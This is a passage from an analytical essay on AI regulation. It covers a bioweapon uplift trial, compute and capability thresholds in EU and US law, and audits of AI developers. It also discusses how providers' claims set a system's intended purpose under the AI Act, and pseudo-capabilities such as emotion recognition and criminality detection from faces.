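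Of the group with AI, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.76). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but none of these differences was significant either. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

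"Not significant" can easily be misread as "no effect". The completion rates amount to four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(5.2% − 6.6%) ± 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ −1.4 ± 7.5 percentage points

The true effect could therefore be anything from about 9 points worse to 6 points better. At the upper end, AI would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to nearly 13%. The trial makes it very unlikely that these models enabled even a quarter of novices to finish the work. But it can't rule out that they nearly doubled the small share who could, which would matter for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

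The trial's result also may not hold for models released since, people with more training than its participants, or someone who keeps trying for a year. It is compatible with Anthropic's view that its 2026 models have passed the known-weapons threshold. But it is a reason to distrust inferences from written biology tests alone, because models that did well on those tests in mid-2025 gave novices at most modest help in the lab.

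### How legislators have written the trigger

The AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve. Nobody can apply this definition directly, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of a model above that threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users. Developers of presumed or designated models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

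Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework of the kind described above. They must define risk levels by measurable capabilities, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. Whether a company must have capability thresholds depends on computing power, and the company then writes the thresholds itself.

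California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar structure. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Violations are difficult to prove when a company has promised only to act "as appropriate".

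Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California and the EU, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Officials would therefore presumably enforce the framework, and Anthropic could change the better-known policy without legal consequence.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its deadline for reporting safety incidents is 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

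Congress was still considering rival bills in autumn 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a pure capability trigger. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) states the obvious objection in its title. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a rival draft from Anthropic, under which the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Because it is hard to prove that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, whoever carries the burden of proof will often lose. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that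 part.

### Computing power as a stand-in

Apart from the Sanders bill, these rules use training compute to determine whom they cover. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and computing operations can be counted. A developer can also estimate training compute before training begins.

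A fixed compute threshold, however, will gradually cover more ordinary models as training compute grows. Ansari cites estimates that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in around 20 months, so raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, as some researchers have recommended, would offset less than two years of growth. The Act lets the Commission update the threshold but contains no formula for doing so.

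The opposite error, missing a capable model, is more worrying. *Beyond Training*, another paper by Ansari, identifies three ways models now gain abilities outside the original training run. Developers can have a model reason for longer or produce many answers and choose among them. They can connect it to tools and memory so that it works as an agent. They can also compress abilities that once needed a data centre into a model small enough for a home computer. In Ansari's example, an ability needs 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can compute for longer when it answers. The model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall below both the European and the Californian thresholds, though users would mainly notice that it was slower.

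Regulators also depend on developers to report their own compute. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check the figures. Cloud companies' billing records could help, and software can identify AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, though that figure comes from settings where customers had no reason to disguise their work.

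*Beyond Training* nevertheless concludes that compute thresholds remain useful as a first screen. That seems right, because a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train is worth testing and its developer can afford the tests. But a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

### Models or applications

Wang and colleagues have a more basic objection to rules that apply to a model in every use. A hiring tool, a children's story generator and a coding assistant may all use the same model but can cause quite different harms. Such a rule can refer only to what the model's uses have in common, which is mostly technical facts such as its size. Wang and colleagues call these rules broad in scope but shallow in substance. They also think that testing a model by itself, as California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required, can give a wrong idea of where harm arises, because that depends on users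 and the organisations around them.

They cite EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted a particular technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and got crops with similar commercial traits that may be no safer. A compute threshold gives AI developers the same incentive to reach the same capability another way.

For biological weapons, Wang and colleagues suggest looking at the whole sequence from an idea to an attack. Somebody has to turn the idea into genetic data, the data into a living organism, and the organism into something they can grow, test and release. This requires a laboratory, which a chatbot does not supply. Governments can intervene along the way by screening orders for biological materials, licensing researchers and securing laboratories.

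This case against model-level rules is persuasive for hiring or lending. An employer is an identifiable organisation that can test its system on a defined task and answer to a regulator for the result. The case is much weaker for weapons. Making a biological weapon is already illegal, and a person who intends to do it won't register as a deployer. Frontier developers are few and can act before anyone is hurt. Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They compare catastrophic AI risks with nuclear safety, where waiting for harm would be unacceptable, and they want developers to keep some responsibility for what happens downstream.

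The farming example is also a stronger objection to compute thresholds than to capability thresholds. A developer who reaches a dangerous ability by an unexpected method escapes a rule about computing power, but the model still has the ability. Guarding the later steps instead also requires evidence of capability. Wang and colleagues warn that AI might find ways to make weapons from materials that nobody controls, or combine several difficult steps into one. Officials can't tell whether screening and licensing still work unless someone finds out what the models can do.

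### Who checks the developers

Developers currently do most of the testing of what their models can do. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its rivals would still have scored only 54%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The scores cover what the companies wrote in 2025, which may differ from what they did, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

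That rewriting shows another weakness of voluntary thresholds. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast the technology advances. The argument has some force, but the strictest consequences of crossing a threshold now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic also says that outside bodies should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

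Developers can also fail to apply safeguards that they believe are in place. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lapse that lasted 11 months. Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but no one else was in a position to make it.

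Outside testing is limited. METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before its release, without payment, using five tasks and ten business days of access. The review covered AI research but not biology. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, and METR said it did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

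Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would see confidential records, interview staff and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The proposal has four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to move soon to the next level, where auditors see more and take less on trust. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body to supervise the auditors under government-approved standards, and disclosure of financial ties, since a company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one.

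An audit finding can go out of date within weeks, and Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly that can happen. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, people could solve all its environments and frontier models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3% with the standard set-up. If a law had set a threshold of 80% on this test, the software around the model would have determined whether Astra crossed it.

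## How law turns what is said about a system into its purpose

A rule triggered by claims avoids this dependence on test conditions, because the evidence that brings a system under the rule is mostly what its provider has written. An official can read a sales page without access to the model. The hard part is determining a single legal purpose from brochures, contracts and manuals, some of which may contradict each other.

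### Kinds of claim

The simplest claims are express ones, such as a web page stating that software detects stress in callers' voices. Other claims are implied. A provider who names a product "HonestHire", or puts a happy or angry face beside each employee's name on a manager's screen, shows buyers what the product is for without stating it. An official who relies on an implied claim has to argue about how buyers would understand it, so a provider with something to hide will prefer to imply its claims.

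A *disclaimer* is a claim about what a system is not for. The same wording can be an honest warning or a way to keep earning income from a use while leaving the customer responsible for it. Deployers also make claims, as when an employer tells staff that a chatbot can spot dishonesty.

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose solely by the provider's claims. It is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as specified in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Marketing staff want a product to sound widely useful, while whoever prepares the technical file for regulators has reason to keep the description narrow. Both descriptions count, so the provider can't simply point to the more convenient one. A name or screen design also counts, at least as far as it appears in these materials.

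The definition leaves out whether the system works and what customers do with it. The intended purpose affects a system's classification. Authorities also use it to judge whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, so a provider who describes a narrow purpose has less to demonstrate.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the fullest official account of how to read these materials. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, more than three months after the legal deadline. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, and *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission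 expects to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one yet, so the details below may change.

The European Commission treats a system's intended purpose as the only relevant test of whether it falls under one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Adding a human reviewer makes no difference, because a tool for ranking applicants still has that purpose when somebody checks the ranking. A provider also cannot avoid the listing by splitting the job among several modules that each look harmless, since the Commission would assess them together as one system. A provider can still claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people.

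Exclusions in the terms of use have little effect by themselves. If a provider's terms forbid recruitment but its advertising shows a manager using the system to shortlist candidates, the Commission would go by the advertising. Providers must describe limits on use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all their materials. In *AI Act Update*, the lawyers Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise companies to review what their marketing and technical teams write, so that a stray phrase does not bring a product into the high-risk category.

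Paragraph 12 of the draft, on general-purpose systems, has caused the most argument. If a provider presents a system as useful for more or less anything and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, "in particular" where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

BSA, the software industry's trade association, objects in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that this turns a test of purpose into a test of capability. It argues that general-purpose systems can by nature do many things, and that no provider can technically rule out every foreseeable high-risk use. BSA wants the Commission to delete the reference to feasible and foreseeable uses. A member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, writing as abeldantas,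 replies in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that the paragraph covers systems presented as able to do anything, but not capable systems whose providers genuinely exclude the sensitive uses. Providers have already trained chatbots to refuse to explain how to make bombs, so they can exclude other uses too.

BSA overstates its case. Paragraph 12 is mainly about how a provider describes the system, and a provider can describe limits without making every breach impossible. But the words about feasible uses do make capability relevant, as a reason to read a vague description broadly. The comparison with bombs is not very convincing either. A request for a bomb recipe is fairly easy to recognise, but a recruiter who asks a chatbot to compare five CVs may type almost the same words as a careers adviser helping five students. A model trained to refuse the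 recruiter would often refuse the adviser.

Under EU law, an AI system in a physical product can count as a safety component either because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Parliament and Council kept the second test when they amended the AI Act in the Digital Omnibus. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) gives the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The provider may sell it purely to save energy, but a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Engineers can trace that danger without relying on the provider's claims. Tracing the harm from a hiring tool is much harder because its failures look like ordinary rejections.

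### When a deployer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties in three cases. It may change a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, or substantially modify one that remains high-risk. The deployer, as the new provider, must then classify the system, document it and show that it complies. Unless a clear disclaimer has released the original provider from the duty to help, it must tell the new provider about known limitations and failures where relevant.

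Read together with paragraph 12, this has the odd result that an employer's legal position can depend on the provider's sales material. Suppose an employer uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants. If the provider has advertised it for every office task, the system was arguably high-risk from the start, so the employer has not changed its purpose and the provider keeps the main duties. If the provider has consistently excluded recruitment, the same use changes the system's purpose, and the employer becomes the provider, with no right to the documents it needs.

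DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) starts from the view that the user of such a tool defines its intended purpose. That view fits a chatbot whose provider has excluded the use, but Article 3(12) refers to the provider's intention. DLA Piper also accepts that paragraph 12 complicates matters for providers who market their tools broadly. BSA fears that two companies will end up sharing responsibility for one system. The Commission's separate guidelines on Article 25, now in preparation, would be the natural place to settle this.

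The Act also defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Such misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk, but the provider of a system that is already high-risk must consider it when managing risks. Paragraph 12 narrows the category, because a foreseeable use that the provider has failed to exclude may count as part of the intended purpose. Ranking applicants with a chatbot could therefore be either intended use or misuse, depending on how well the provider has ruled it out.

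### Two wordings in Article 5

The emotion ban's wording specifies an aim ("to infer emotions") and the nudification ban's specifies an output ("generates or manipulates"), so an authority has to prove different things under each. *Recital 44*, in the Act's preamble as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the banned emotion systems as those "intended to be used to detect the emotional state" of people, and gives their limited reliability as one reason for the ban. An authority can prove this aim without testing the software, using a sales page, a training manual or a screen that labels an employee "frustrated". Proof becomes difficult only when the vendor avoids words for emotions.

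Under the nudification ban, an investigator can gather evidence by uploading a photograph to a system and examining the output. But the ban, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), applies only if the image is realistic, shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, and was made without that person's explicit consent. An image doesn't show whether its subject consented, so the European Parliament and Council expect providers of systems meant for such images to distribute those systems in a way that allows consent to be collected and demonstrated.

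Consent is irrelevant for child sexual abuse material, but testing whether a system can generate it may be a crime if national law provides no defence. Where such a defence exists, the preamble to the Digital Omnibus leaves room for *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

The purpose for which an image generator is sold still affects what the authority must prove. If the intended purpose is to make the prohibited images, the authority need not examine the safeguards. Otherwise, it must show that the safeguards are inadequate and that users can produce such images repeatedly without significant technical modification. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

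The European Parliament and Council gave no number for "sufficiently", and it will be hard to choose one. Imagine a filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance that a user who tries 100 times gets at least one image is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The provider could point out that an average user would find the filter nearly perfect, while the authority could point out that a persistent user would probably defeat it in an afternoon.

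Whether a deployer breaks the ban depends on their purpose. Someone who uses a poorly protected generator to make holiday cards does not break it, even if the generator accidentally produces a prohibited image, but someone who sets out to make such an image does. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

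### Renaming, disclaimers and improvised lie detection

Suppose a vendor sells software that analyses workers' faces on video calls and reports boredom and frustration. After the ban, the vendor combines these into an "engagement score" and changes nothing else. Under Article 3(12), an authority has a good chance of detecting this, because technical documentation counts towards the system's purpose and ought to show if the engineers trained the model on faces labelled "bored" and "interested". Freshfields also reports that the Commission's examples of emotion recognition include software that measures customers' satisfaction from the tone, pitch and volume of their voices, although "satisfaction" sounds like an ordinary business measure.

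If a vendor keeps thin records, the authority could run the old and new versions of the software on the same recordings. If the engagement score is just the old boredom score reversed, only the name has changed. This would be a technical test, but a fairly easy one, because the authority would need to show what the software calculates without establishing whether anyone is bored.

A vendor trying to avoid the ban would do better to call its output a "fatigue score" than an "engagement score", because emotion recognition does not include physical states such as fatigue. Even then, a tool that monitors workers' performance would probably be high-risk under the employment heading of Annex III, so the vendor would have exchanged a ban for duties that do not apply until December 2027.

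Disclaimers raise a different problem when users ignore them. A company that provides a writing assistant might exclude recruitment in its terms, advertising and manual. On the Commission's approach, the system stays out of the high-risk category, and an employer who uses it to rank applicants becomes the provider. But the company might then learn from its usage records that a third of its business customers use it this way. Article 3(12) refers to what the provider has communicated, not what it has learned, and the provider classifies the system before putting it on the market. The draft's general principles do not clearly oblige the company to reconsider the classification when customers ignore the exclusion.

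The nudification ban handles this better because it requires a provider relying on safeguards to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A similar duty could apply to disclaimers. Once a provider knows that an excluded use is common, it would have to take reasonable steps to stop it or accept that the use has become part of the system's purpose. This would give providers a reason either to watch their customers more closely or to avoid finding out, so the duty should also cover reports from outsiders.

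The hardest case is an employer who pastes interview transcripts into a general chatbot and asks which applicants are lying. Evaluating candidates is a use listed in the Act, though the entry on polygraphs does not apply because it concerns public authorities such as police and border agencies. Judging a person's honesty from personal data is almost certainly profiling, so the exemption for minor tasks is unavailable. If the chatbot was not already high-risk, the employer becomes its provider and would eventually have to document how accurately it detects lies, though nobody has shown that it can.

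The legal answer is reasonably good, but an authority may never get to apply it, because the only claim that the chatbot can judge honesty may be a sentence a recruiter typed into a private chat window. It appears in no brochure, the chatbot's provider may not know about it, and the rejected applicant has no reason to suspect it. It is also unclear whether a recruiter who does this once, against company policy, has changed the system's purpose or merely misused it.

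### The argument for claim triggers

The case for claim triggers is that authorities can learn of a claim before anyone is hurt, check it with few resources, and fairly hold the provider to it because the provider chose to make it.

The argument about timing is strong for products with a single use. The provider must settle the purpose before the sale, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. But this gives advance notice only of uses that somebody announces, not of the lie detector that the employer improvises after the sale.

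Checking a claim certainly takes less work than running a laboratory trial with 153 novices, but it isn't always easy. The Annex III part of the Commission's draft runs to nearly 150 pages, largely because so many tools fall near a boundary. DLA Piper expects continuing disputes over whether a hiring tool "materially influences" a decision, since software sold as support may settle the outcome in practice when it filters thousands of applications. Resolving these disputes requires evidence about how people work, which a brochure will not contain. Industry finds the draft unclear, and CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* describes a civil society group's similar warning that several examples in the draft could lead to inconsistent application.

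Letting providers choose their claims makes the rule fair, because a company that doesn't want the duties can stay out of the sensitive market. It also makes the rule easy to game, and advice to edit marketing material can help a company do either. Gaming is limited because sellers need their claims. A vendor that can't tell employers its software detects stress will struggle to explain why they should buy it, so dropping the claim usually means losing the sale. This limit hardly affects a general chatbot. Its provider can remove every mention of recruitment from its website and lose few recruiters, because they already know the chatbot will rank CVs if they ask.

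## Claimed abilities that do not exist

A vendor that depends on a claim to sell its product has a reason to keep making the claim even if it is false. If it is false, the claimed ability is a pseudo-capability. This term is narrower than *hype*, which *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines as any claim about performance without empirical or rigorous theoretical support, because some unsupported claims turn out to be true. A regulator often knows at first only that a claim is unsupported, and has to work out whether this product lacks the ability or no product could ever have it.

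In 2022, Raji and colleagues laid much of the groundwork for this question by sorting AI failures by cause. From a repository of over 800 AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalism professionals, they kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which somebody had presented the technology as AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the reported harm. Some systems were built for impossible tasks. Others were badly engineered, failed because of conditions that arose after release, or came with false or exaggerated descriptions of what they did. The sample shows how varied such failures are, but it can't show how common they are because it contains only reported failures.

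In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) uses the name *Impossible AI* for systems that attempt impossible tasks, where, as Raji and colleagues put it, "no specific AI developed for the task can ever possibly work". Sharma's main examples are emotion recognition, predictive policing and software that infers gender or sexuality. Sharma takes these from the literature without defending each one, and leaves open which systems belong in the category and whether "Impossible AI" is the right term.

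### Four kinds of missing ability

An ability is conceptually impossible when the thing to be detected is incoherent or has no plausible connection with what the system observes. The usual example is software that claims to recognise criminals by their faces. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, imagine five photographs of one person: before ever thinking of committing a crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. A developer has to label each photograph "criminal" or "non-criminal". Every way of labelling them implies either that people are born criminals or that a decision, an act or a verdict changes the face. Laws also vary, so the same cannabis user may be a criminal in one American state but not in another.

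Other abilities are possible in principle but not in practice, because the developer cannot get accurate data. Raji and colleagues cite IBM's attempts to support cancer treatment with its Watson system. American health records are fragmented, often wrong and organised around billing. In one project IBM used synthetic patients instead of real ones, and the system gave "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. A developer with better records might succeed, and Raji and colleagues accept that a task can be impossible for some developers but not others. They also put many predictive policing tools in this group.

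Sometimes a company claims an ability that software could have but its product does not have yet. The start-up ScaleFactor attracted investors with software that it said could replace small businesses' accountants. According to former employees, dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work, and some customers received books full of errors.

The last kind of pseudo-capability is an overstated version of a real ability. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do. Outside researchers found that this was untrue when judges saw whole documents instead of single sentences, or when the system was compared with expert translators.

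These differences affect what a rule should require. Accuracy tests make sense for translation or accounting software, because a seller whose product fails can improve it or claim less for it. Requiring a criminality detector to be more accurate is pointless if there are no correct answers to check its labels against, and a certificate of compliance would help the vendor sell it.

### High accuracy without the ability

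In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) class criminality detectors as a type of physiognomic AI, named after physiognomy, the ancient practice of judging character from the face. Their definition, as *Facing Identity* (2024) quotes it, covers using software to "infer or create hierarchies" of people's body composition, protected status, perceived character, capabilities or future from their physical or behavioural characteristics. The nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso held a similar belief, that born criminals had distinctive features. Later researchers discredited his work because it lacked valid control groups.

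Some modern studies have much the same fault. In 2020, Hashemi and Hall reported that their software distinguished criminals from non-criminals with 97% accuracy. Bowyer and colleagues found that every "criminal" image was a printed police mugshot digitised with the same model of camera, while the other images came from five collections of ordinary photographs. The software could have scored well by recognising the camera. Hashemi and Hall later agreed to retract the paper.

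To show how easily a system can appear to have an ability it lacks, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on mugshots and on photographs from an unrelated public collection. It was 95.86% accurate on new images from the same two sources. They then gave it 689 portraits from a third source. Probably almost none of the people in these portraits had ever been convicted of a crime, but the classifier labelled 63% of them criminals.

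Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, accept that the reliable patterns software finds are real but dispute what they mean. One of their examples is a 2018 study by Wang and Kosinski, whose software guessed sexual orientation from photographs with 81% accuracy for men and 71% for women. The strongest signal was head tilt and camera angle, and glasses, make-up and facial hair also contributed.

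In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models from Google and OpenAI to alter 1,002 computer-generated faces to look gay or straight. Classifiers could then tell the two sets apart with 83% to 88% accuracy, compared with about 50% when both sets were made with the same instruction. The classifiers had learned the image models' stereotypes, since none of these people exists or has a sexual orientation to detect. When asked whether a person in a photograph was gay, both image models consistently refused to guess.

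### How a system that does not work does harm

The argument that such systems are dangerous has three premises: people act on the output, the person affected cannot contest it, and the error looks objective.

Organisations often fail to notice that a product does not work. In Britain, the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to find people who had paid somebody else to take their English test. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although Raji and colleagues recount that it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests classed as invalid, between about 340 and 10,200 of the findings were wrong. But organisations do sometimes notice that a product is failing. The cancer centre MD Anderson cancelled its Watson contracts after spending $62 million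 without results. Doctors can compare a treatment recommendation with their own judgement, which Home Office officials could not do with a voice match.

The second premise is too strong. About 12,500 people appealed against the visa decisions and 3,600 won, though only a fraction of them won by disproving the allegation of cheating. In Idaho, people whose disability assistance had been cut asked how the state's formula worked and learned that it was a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose it. The state had built the formula after discarding two-thirds of its records because of errors, and the officials who heard appeals thought they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results. So people can contest these decisions, but often only with lawyers and years of effort. Pseudo-capabilities make it harder still. Somebody wrongly matched to a suspect's face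 may be able to prove that they were elsewhere, but it's hard to imagine what would disprove a score for untrustworthiness.

Most of the evidence that errors look objective comes from sellers and researchers. The Israeli company Faception, which claims to identify terrorists from their faces, says its product is "objective like blood testing". Andrews and colleagues quote several studies that describe their software as free of human bias, although people supplied the labels it learned from. These statements don't show that buyers are convinced. Better evidence comes from Idaho, where appeal officials deferred to a formula that was wrong.

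Who can experiment with the product also matters. *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes a test of a free app meant to read character from a photograph. The app classified the writer as a bear when his expression was neutral and as a horse when he smiled, although his clothes and the lighting were the same. A job applicant assessed by a similar product would probably see one result at most.

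The argument doesn't need the third premise as long as someone gives the output some weight. The harm depends partly on what the system replaces. A worthless score may treat applicants no worse on average than an interviewer's worthless hunch. But a product sold to a hundred employers can reject the same person a hundred times, which is less likely with interviewers because their hunches differ. The product's mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Andrews and colleagues point out that clothing, grooming, arrest and conviction all vary with income, so a "criminality" score may penalise people for looking poor.

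### Criti-hype and the wording of bans

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the term *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts a seller's claims and so helps to spread them. Raji and colleagues mention the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, whose supposed power to influence voters alarmed many critics, although its personality scores were reportedly "barely better than chance". *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises later work in which Vinsel complains that academics who denounce the harms of technology often prefer to study newly hyped inventions that few people yet use.

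Sharma applies the idea to US senator Jeff Merkley's worry that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. That fear might lead to a ban on using the software at protests, which would leave job applicants and criminal suspects exposed to it. Sharma predicts that the ban would also lend support to the manufacturers' claims and speed up sales for other uses. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly argues that words such as "understand" and "decide" lead audiences to infer abilities that systems lack.

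A law can name an ability without accepting that it exists, so a ban on "emotion recognition" does not necessarily make Merkley's mistake. A ban on selling cures for old age, for example, would not concede that anybody has one. Stark and Hutson want lawmakers to declare physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive *per se*, which would name the practice in order to reject it. Lawmakers can also use "infer", the verb in the EU's workplace ban, instead of "recognise" or "detect", which imply success.

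Sharma's objection applies more strongly to partial bans. If legislators forbid a tool in offices and schools but let the police use it, people may reasonably conclude that the legislators think it works. Legislators can explain that they don't, but that won't protect the people the police assess with the tool.

The definition in Stark and Hutson's proposal includes inferring body composition, but Bowyer and colleagues list body mass index among the things software can estimate from a face with reasonable accuracy. Selling such software to employers may well be unfair, but it would be wrong to call it deceptive if it does what the seller claims.

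Accusations of criti-hype can also go out of date. In 2022 Raji and colleagues complained that people worried about the misuse of language models tended to dismiss the models' practical limitations. Anthropic now treats its recent models as past its known-weapons threshold, so the people who worried early were not just repeating advertising. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* objects to the whole approach, arguing that calling something hype is at heart a technical claim, whereas AI is also a series of political projects. For example, a manager may want a stress detector to discipline staff, whether or not it detects stress.

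### Can anyone know that a task is impossible?

Raji and colleagues concede that arguments that a task is impossible sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds. Even the critics disagree about which tasks are impossible. Sharma counts emotion recognition among them, while Bowyer and colleagues consider reading emotions from facial expressions sound and contrast it with criminality detection. Confident claims about what AI cannot do have also held up poorly over time. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), on AI in scientific discovery, finds that strong versions of the view that AI merely reproduces existing knowledge are now harder to defend.

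The most serious challenge on faces comes from Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*. They used software to estimate five personality traits from photographs of about 96,000 business school graduates. Men in the top fifth for "desirable" traits earned 8.4% more in their first jobs than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the gap was 11.8%. Adjusting for school, race, age, attractiveness and features of the photograph such as smiling reduced the gaps to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. In the 2026 version, they add that people earn more when their estimated traits suit their occupation.

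This evidence is harder to dismiss than the mugshot studies, but it does not establish that the software reads personality. The pay figures are a data company's estimates, based on factors such as employer, position and location. "Desirable" traits are those that were associated with better outcomes in the same data. If employers favour people who look conscientious, a photograph could predict pay without showing whether the person is conscientious.

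The direct evidence on personality is weaker. When the software's original developers compared its scores with people's own questionnaire answers, the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.36. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the chance that the software puts two random people in the same order as their questionnaires is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the correlation. That gives about 54% for the weakest trait and 62% for the strongest, compared with 50% for a coin. Andrews and colleagues include the original study among their examples of revived physiognomy, and object that it did not rule out other explanations for the match. Even at face value, 62% might interest an economist with 96,000 photographs, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two applicants. The ability to judge an individual's personality from a photograph is therefore better described as overstated than as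 proven impossible.

Future progress cannot rescue every claim, however. Let *Y* be a person's trait, *X* their photograph and *f* any program that has only the photograph to go on. A basic result in information theory, the data processing inequality, states that

I(*f*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

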